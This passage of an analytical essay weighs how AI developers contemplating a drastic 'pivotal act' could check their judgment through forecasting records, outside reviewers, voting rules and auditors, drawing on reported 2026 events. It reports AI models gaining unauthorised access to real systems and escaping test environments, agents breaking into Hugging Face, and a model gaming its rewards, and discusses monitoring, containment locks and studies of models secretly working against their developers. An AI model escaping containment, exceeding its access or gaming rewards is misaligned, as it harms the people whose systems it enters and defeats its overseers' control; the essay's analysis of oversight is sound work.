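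A small correction also shows how imprecise verbal risk ratings are. In June, the alignment risk of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was rated "low" in the summary of their system card but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic changed the summary to match on 25 June. This was an ordinary editing slip, but even a reader who knew the evidence couldn't have worked out which rating was wrong. If the summary had put the risk at 3% and the body at 0.3%, the difference would have been obvious.

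METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has also questioned the reasoning behind one of the ratings, Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this rating, and found significant problems with the report's analytical rigour. The rating could still be correct, but a correct rating that is badly supported is not evidence of good judgment.

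Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic used to give its models a series of research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them to rule out danger. It now depends mainly on its staff's experience with the model and on internal measures that it only partly publishes. Outsiders can therefore infer little from a good record on the old tests about the judgment that replaced them.

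### Safeguards that were weaker than developers thought

Safeguards are easier to check than vague ratings because they either work or don't, and in 2026 developers found several that had failed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing. The models were running without their usual restrictions, in an outside company's test environment that should not have been connected to the internet. Anthropic had looked for such incidents because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had got out of a closed test environment. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

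Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence where it needed several. It had also monitored tests too little, especially those run by outside companies, and had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Mowshowitz asks how the company can be sure it would notice a dangerous model when it didn't notice these incidents until it carried out a large review of past tests.

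A few failures don't prove that a developer was overconfident. If each of 100 test environments has a 1% chance of being set up wrongly, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be, and a developer who estimated 1% for each would have been right. Developers run some tests many thousands of times, so even unlikely accidents will happen. The delay in noticing is harder to excuse, because a developer who knows that rare accidents are likely somewhere should be checking for them.

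There were earlier signs in April, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected users and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors posed significant risks with that model, but warned that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. That April it also stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed tasks had stayed in use too long because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, adds that a filter against help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Anthropic later raised its estimate of that risk.

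Of these events, the dismissed warnings are probably closest to the error that would matter most in a pivotal act. People who expected the tasks to be fine overruled the monitors' warnings. But Anthropic's staff didn't always explain away bad news. In February they had thrown away three days of training after seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards. These events show that the company often takes warnings seriously but has repeatedly trusted its safeguards too much.

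Most of these failures are public because Anthropic chose to publish them, so it would be unfair to conclude from them that the company has worse judgment than its rivals. Mowshowitz says he would have expected at least as many mistakes but less openness about them. A developer that disclosed nothing would look better calibrated but might be much worse. For the same reason, a team shouldn't count its rivals' published failures against them unless it has published its own.

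### A record that would count in a team's favour

The most useful record would be dated predictions about how the team's own systems will fail. The team would publish them before the tests, and other people would score them. Before releasing a model, a company could give a probability that outside testers will get the model to break a particular rule within a month, or that the company will discover within six months that a safeguard it relied on wasn't working. It could also predict how often the model will try to get around restrictions in real use.

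Predictions like these would have made 2026 much more informative. Suppose that in April a developer had given a 5% chance that by August it would discover unauthorised access to outside systems during its tests. After the July incidents, that forecast would have scored 0.90, while a forecast of 40% would have scored 0.36. Neither score would prove much alone, but a company that released six models in a year, with 20 predictions each, would have 120 scored forecasts. That is plenty to distinguish a forecaster who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 80%, as long as the questions are reasonably independent.

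The company shouldn't choose all the questions itself, because it could fill the list with easy ones. It would be better if rivals also predicted the results of the same tests. If everyone gives 98% to an easy question, nobody gains much by getting it right. Where the companies disagree, the results begin to provide a record on disputed cases, which is what a team most needs. Somebody also has to fix the full list in advance, so that a company can't quietly drop the predictions that went badly.

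Companies have reasons not to publish predictions about their own systems. A company wouldn't want headlines about how it expects its safeguards to fail, and a detailed prediction might help an attacker. It could give sensitive predictions to the people who score them and publish them later. If it refused even that, outsiders would have little reason to believe its claim to know its systems unusually well.

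A bad record on these questions would count heavily against a team. If it can't predict when a chatbot will break its rules, it has no good reason to trust its predictions of what a far more powerful AI will do when nobody can stop it. A good record would be weaker evidence in the team's favour, because it would still come from weaker systems in situations the team could survive. In the example of the AI that might recognise tests, a team that predicted every test result correctly should still be no more than 83% confident.

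## Whether outside review could correct the error

Even a team with a perfect forecasting record would have doubts that it couldn't resolve by testing its own AI, so it might ask outsiders to check its judgment. A reviewer whose errors differ from the team's could catch the mistake that made the team more optimistic than its peers.

Most of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose rely on other people's judgment. Under their *principle of conformity*, when any one of several agents could act alone for the common good, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group acts neither too often nor too rarely.

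### How five teams could decide together

The agents could follow the principle in several ways. They could pool their data and reasoning before anyone decides, or each could raise its own bar for acting. They could also keep their opinions and leave the decision to an existing institution, a majority vote or one arbitrary member. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, not very seriously, the tallest member, who would act if it thought the initiative was good, while everyone else held back.

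They compare these rules for five agents by their expected gain or loss. The table gives the corresponding error rates, again assuming independent errors with a standard deviation of 1:

| How the five teams decide | A harmful act happens (true value −1) | A good act doesn't happen (true value +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | almost never |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
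| Each raises its bar to about 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| They pool their data | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Letting the tallest person decide removes the selection effect, because height has nothing to do with optimism, but it leaves the ordinary error of a single judge. A majority vote follows the middle estimate, so one wildly optimistic team can't change the result. Pooling the estimates does better still because it takes account of how strongly each team feels, but a majority vote provides most of the benefit.

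Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among the teams able to act leaves out those that dropped out earlier because they disliked the idea. In the earlier example of twenty organisations, the three that carry on would vote 3–0 in favour, while all twenty would vote 17–3 against. They also consider excluding from the vote any agent that will go ahead whatever the result, since the others would be giving up a freedom that it keeps. A team secretly preparing a pivotal act could be such an agent.

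Deferring to institutions is easier because they already exist. After two studies that some people thought could help bioweapons developers, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content and seek outside advice on whether to publish them. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have stopped the least cautious editor from deciding for everyone. National laws work less well when the consequences are global. If each country follows only its own laws, the country most in favor of an initiative is the most likely to allow it, so the unilateralist's curse recurs among countries.

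At least one group rule has worked. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

Waiting was easier for the microbiologists than it would be for AI developers, because their meeting was less than a year away and nobody thought a rival laboratory would destroy the world in the meantime. The 2015 summit on editing human embryos asked for similar restraint with no end date, and He Jiankui ignored that request within three years.

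### What approval from three reviewers is worth

A company would probably rather choose reviewers than poll its rivals. Suppose three reviewers judge its plan for a pivotal act independently, and each is right 75% of the time. Each then has a 25% chance of approving a bad plan, and the chance that all three approve it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%.

| Rule for approval | A bad plan passes | A good plan fails | Approval multiplies the odds that the plan is good by |
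|---|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 58% | 1.6% | 1.7 |
| A majority must approve | 16% | 16% | 5.4 |
| All three must approve | 1.6% | 58% | 27 |

In an earlier example, a team whose four rivals had all declined had odds of 1 to 27, or a 3.6% chance, that its act was good. Unanimous approval from three new reviewers would raise that chance to 50%, approval by a majority to 17%, and approval by at least one to only 6%. So review can make up for the selection effect, but it takes several independent reviewers and a strict rule.

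The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If good and bad plans are equally common, unanimity is better than a majority once passing a bad plan does more than three times as much harm as blocking a good one. That condition is easy to meet if a bad plan could kill everyone and the world would probably be fine without a good one. A desperate team will disagree, because it thinks everyone will also die if a good plan is blocked. But even if the two mistakes are equally harmful, unanimity is better when bad plans outnumber good ones by more than three to one.

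A team can get around a strict rule by asking another reviewer each time one says no. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 25% chance of approving a bad plan and a 75% chance of approving a good one. If the team is prepared to ask five reviewers, a bad plan has a 76% chance of getting at least one approval, and with ten the chance is 94%. If the team asks up to ten and announces only the approval, someone who thinks it asked just one will triple their odds that the plan is good, when those odds should barely change.

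A team can shop for a favorable reviewer without being dishonest. It may sincerely believe that the first reviewer misunderstood the plan and the second was biased against AI companies, and then be relieved when a third seems to understand it. It can also shop among countries for a government that will approve. The obvious safeguard is to name all the reviewers before any of them starts, and to record every verdict with someone outside the team.

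Under unanimity, the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A country may do so out of self-interest or because it honestly misjudges what would be best for the world. Adding reviewers makes mistaken vetoes more likely, and with five reviewers instead of three, unanimity would block 76% of good plans.

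Reviewers can also discount their own objections when everyone else agrees, as jurors do. A panel could reduce this problem by having each reviewer write down a verdict and reasons before they confer.

### Reviewers who think like the team

The three reviewers in the example were fully independent of one another and of the team. Armstrong describes a case in which reviewers were not. Some virologists study flu viruses by modifying them in ways that could make them more dangerous. When critics warned that such a virus might escape, or that terrorists might copy the methods, the virologists relied on internal reviews, reviews by "researchers with closely aligned priorities", and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge.

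Armstrong thinks it is natural for researchers to defend their own work, and practically obligatory in a competitive field, so he doesn't accuse them of bad faith. He objects that scientists developed these reviews for ordinary research, and that there is no reason to think they work for a small chance of an enormous disaster. Because such disasters are rare, any estimate of the danger depends heavily on the model behind it. People will disagree widely if their models differ, which strengthens the unilateralist's curse, and they can all miss the same thing if they share a model.

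Suppose half of the bad plans that fool a team rely on an assumption that its reviewers share, such as the belief that a deceptive AI couldn't pass a certain test. The reviewers will approve all of those plans, so at least half of the bad plans that reach them will pass, even if approval must be unanimous. Adding reviewers from the same background wouldn't stop those plans.

Shared errors also weaken the better rules in the five-team comparison. If half of the variance in the teams' errors is common to all five, pooling their data lets a harmful act through 10% of the time instead of 1.3%. That is still better than the 16% that results from letting the tallest team decide, but no longer by much.

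A reviewer can therefore be less expert than the team and still be more useful than a like-minded expert. A reviewer who only repeats the team's reasoning adds nothing. If a reviewer is right just 65% of the time but makes mistakes unrelated to the team's, their approval nearly doubles the odds that a plan is good. Alignment is a small field, so a company may have to look hard for people who understand its AI but learned to think about alignment somewhere else.

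### When the plan has to stay secret

A team may be unable to seek outside review without losing its chance to carry out the act. Developers who learned that the team planned to melt their GPUs could hide their hardware, defend it or try to act first. A government could seize the team's AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch expects that a lab known to have such a plan would frighten other labs into hurrying. A team that asked for permission and accepted a refusal might therefore still have made the race worse by revealing its plan.

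Each reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak. If each person who hears of the plan has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, telling six people creates an 11% risk and telling fifty creates a 64% risk.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for agents who can't communicate. Each should imagine a vote among everyone capable of acting, and act only if it thinks a majority would be in favour. They accept that people tend to overestimate how many others share their views, but expect the rule to help somewhat if optimists realise they are optimists.

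A team planning a secret pivotal act can't easily claim that it would win this imaginary vote, since it is hiding the plan largely because it expects the others to object. It could fairly reply that its rivals would object only to protect their businesses. But then it should honestly estimate how many people who understand the danger and have no business to protect would say yes.

Secrecy also rules out less outside review than a team might suppose. In the earlier inequality, a team acts if *a* × *s* > *q*, where *a* is the chance that its AI is aligned well enough, *s* is the chance that the act then succeeds, and *q* is the chance that the world avoids catastrophe without the act. Reviewers need to know the plan only to estimate *s*. Outsiders could estimate *a* by examining the AI, and forecasters could estimate *q* without knowing that the team exists. The desperate team, whose error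 is about *q*, would benefit greatly from such a forecast and would risk little by asking for one.

A separate review of *a* has limits, because how well aligned an AI must be depends on what it will do. A reviewer who judged an AI safe to write software unsupervised wouldn't have shown that it was safe to direct nanomachines all over the world. Somebody who knew the whole plan would still have to combine the answers. The Manhattan Project checked in secret whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but it used its own physicists, and an internal check does little to correct assumptions the team shares.

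### Letting other people act

Critch would rather avoid the secrecy by having AI companies show their evidence to outsiders and let others act. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he thinks humanity should have devices that can disable hardware to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes or a country develops AI recklessly. Non-nuclear emitters of electromagnetic pulses are one example. But he objects to AI developers planning to build and use these devices themselves.

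Critch calls the alternative to a pivotal act a pivotal process, in which many institutions each make part of a change that one institution would otherwise impose. His example is an "AI immune system," a much more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. One state might design the emitters while others install them on their own territory. Critch thinks this is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because the participants don't have to work in secret or recruit people who are comfortable attacking their neighbours.

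Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's proposal sounds gentler only because it leaves out the details. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such things are. Other readers doubted that the immune system would work. One asked what it would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. Another argued that a system complex enough to recognise rogue AI would probably be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack.

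These objections weaken the example more than the principle, and Critch had asked readers not to worry about whether the example would be sufficient. When several institutions must agree, the most optimistic one can't act alone. In the earlier case of five teams and a harmful act, requiring two teams to favor the act instead of one cut its chance from 58% to 18%. But Yudkowsky is right that a process can end in something just as coercive as a pivotal act, and that spreading the work across many countries doesn't make it harmless.

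The more serious reply is that institutions such as the UN may not respond in time. But one commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thought that a shock such as COVID-19 can change institutions' priorities, though it doesn't make them wiser, and that people who have prepared beforehand can then get things done quickly.

The events of 2026 give both views some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that by early October the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of the industry, and leading developers had signed an agreement at the White House to accept outside auditors. Institutions can evidently respond to a highly visible incident within three months. But the agreement was voluntary, and it would do little to reassure a team that expected a catastrophe within six months.

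### Who can review a frontier company now

A company could use an AI for a pivotal act without ever releasing it, so reviewing finished products isn't enough. The executive order President Trump signed in June provides for a month of government access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Neither period would affect a team that didn't plan to publish its model.

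Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AIs for deceptive behaviour, makes a similar point in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development than the stage outside testers usually examine, so a test of the final model couldn't have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. It hoped to become one, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

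In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring in such evaluators and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him. By December, outsiders had these means of checking frontier companies:

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Power to stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of employees | Takes no payment for risk assessments, but Anthropic chose it | None, but it can publish |
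| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI chose it | None, but it can publish |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | Belongs to the British government | None |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Left to each company | Each company chooses its own | None, but they report to a board committee |

METR has the best access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and its practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

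Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is in that tier. If a company can decide which reviews appear, the public may see only the favourable ones, just as if the company had picked reviewers it expected to be favourable.

Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator shouldn't own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits this description fairly well. It says it accepts no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits less clearly. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Tom's Guide points out that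 the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it would have more to lose from writing a hostile report than METR would. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

METR has shown that it will contradict a company that gives it access. Anthropic had supported a favourable risk rating partly with a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An overconfident team needs this kind of correction, but METR did not publish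 the review until 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it concerned.

Secrecy limits even these ordinary reviews. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal data and let METR interview its researchers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. It also quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

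McCandlish's reason is good, and it would apply much more strongly to a team with a pivotal act to hide. But with the evidence redacted, nobody else can look for METR's mistakes. Even a hundred experts agreeing with the redacted report would add almost nothing, because they would all be trusting METR's reading of evidence they can't see.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A team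 would most need the answer to a similar question before attempting a pivotal act.

Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

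Each of the two companies where METR works may believe that its AI is safer than the other's, and neither can inspect its rival. METR can look at both, so it might be able to tell one of them that it is wrong, although its confidentiality terms may prevent it from doing so directly. If both companies come to rely on METR, they will also share any mistake it makes.

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't depend on the companies for money, and a company can't replace it with a friendlier government institute without people noticing. But companies decide which models to share with it, and it has no regulatory power to order them to stop. It also partners with METR, so agreement between the two may be weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected reviewers.

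Under the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI should each have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord isn't legally binding, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge. Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that there is also no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore pick a reviewer who thinks as it does.

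The directors are the most promising part of the accord for correcting the error, because a board can normally overrule a company's managers. They could halt a pivotal act if an auditor warned them in time. They would be no help if they had already approved the plan, or if the managers concealed it.

Illinois has gone further than the accord with an audit law for AI developers, and a legal duty is harder for a company to abandon than a voluntary promise. But an audit requirement doesn't make a company get permission before it acts, and a team that expected to transform the world before its next audit wouldn't be very worried about that audit.

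A company could give a reviewer real power by making itself unable to act alone. For example, it might keep its most capable AI on a closed network that the AI can't leave without a code held by an outside body, which would release the code only if several independent reviewers agreed. It would be difficult for engineers to make sure that neither the staff nor the AI could bypass this lock. The company would also have to install it well before any crisis, since a team that already believes everyone will die unless it acts would have a strong reason to refuse.
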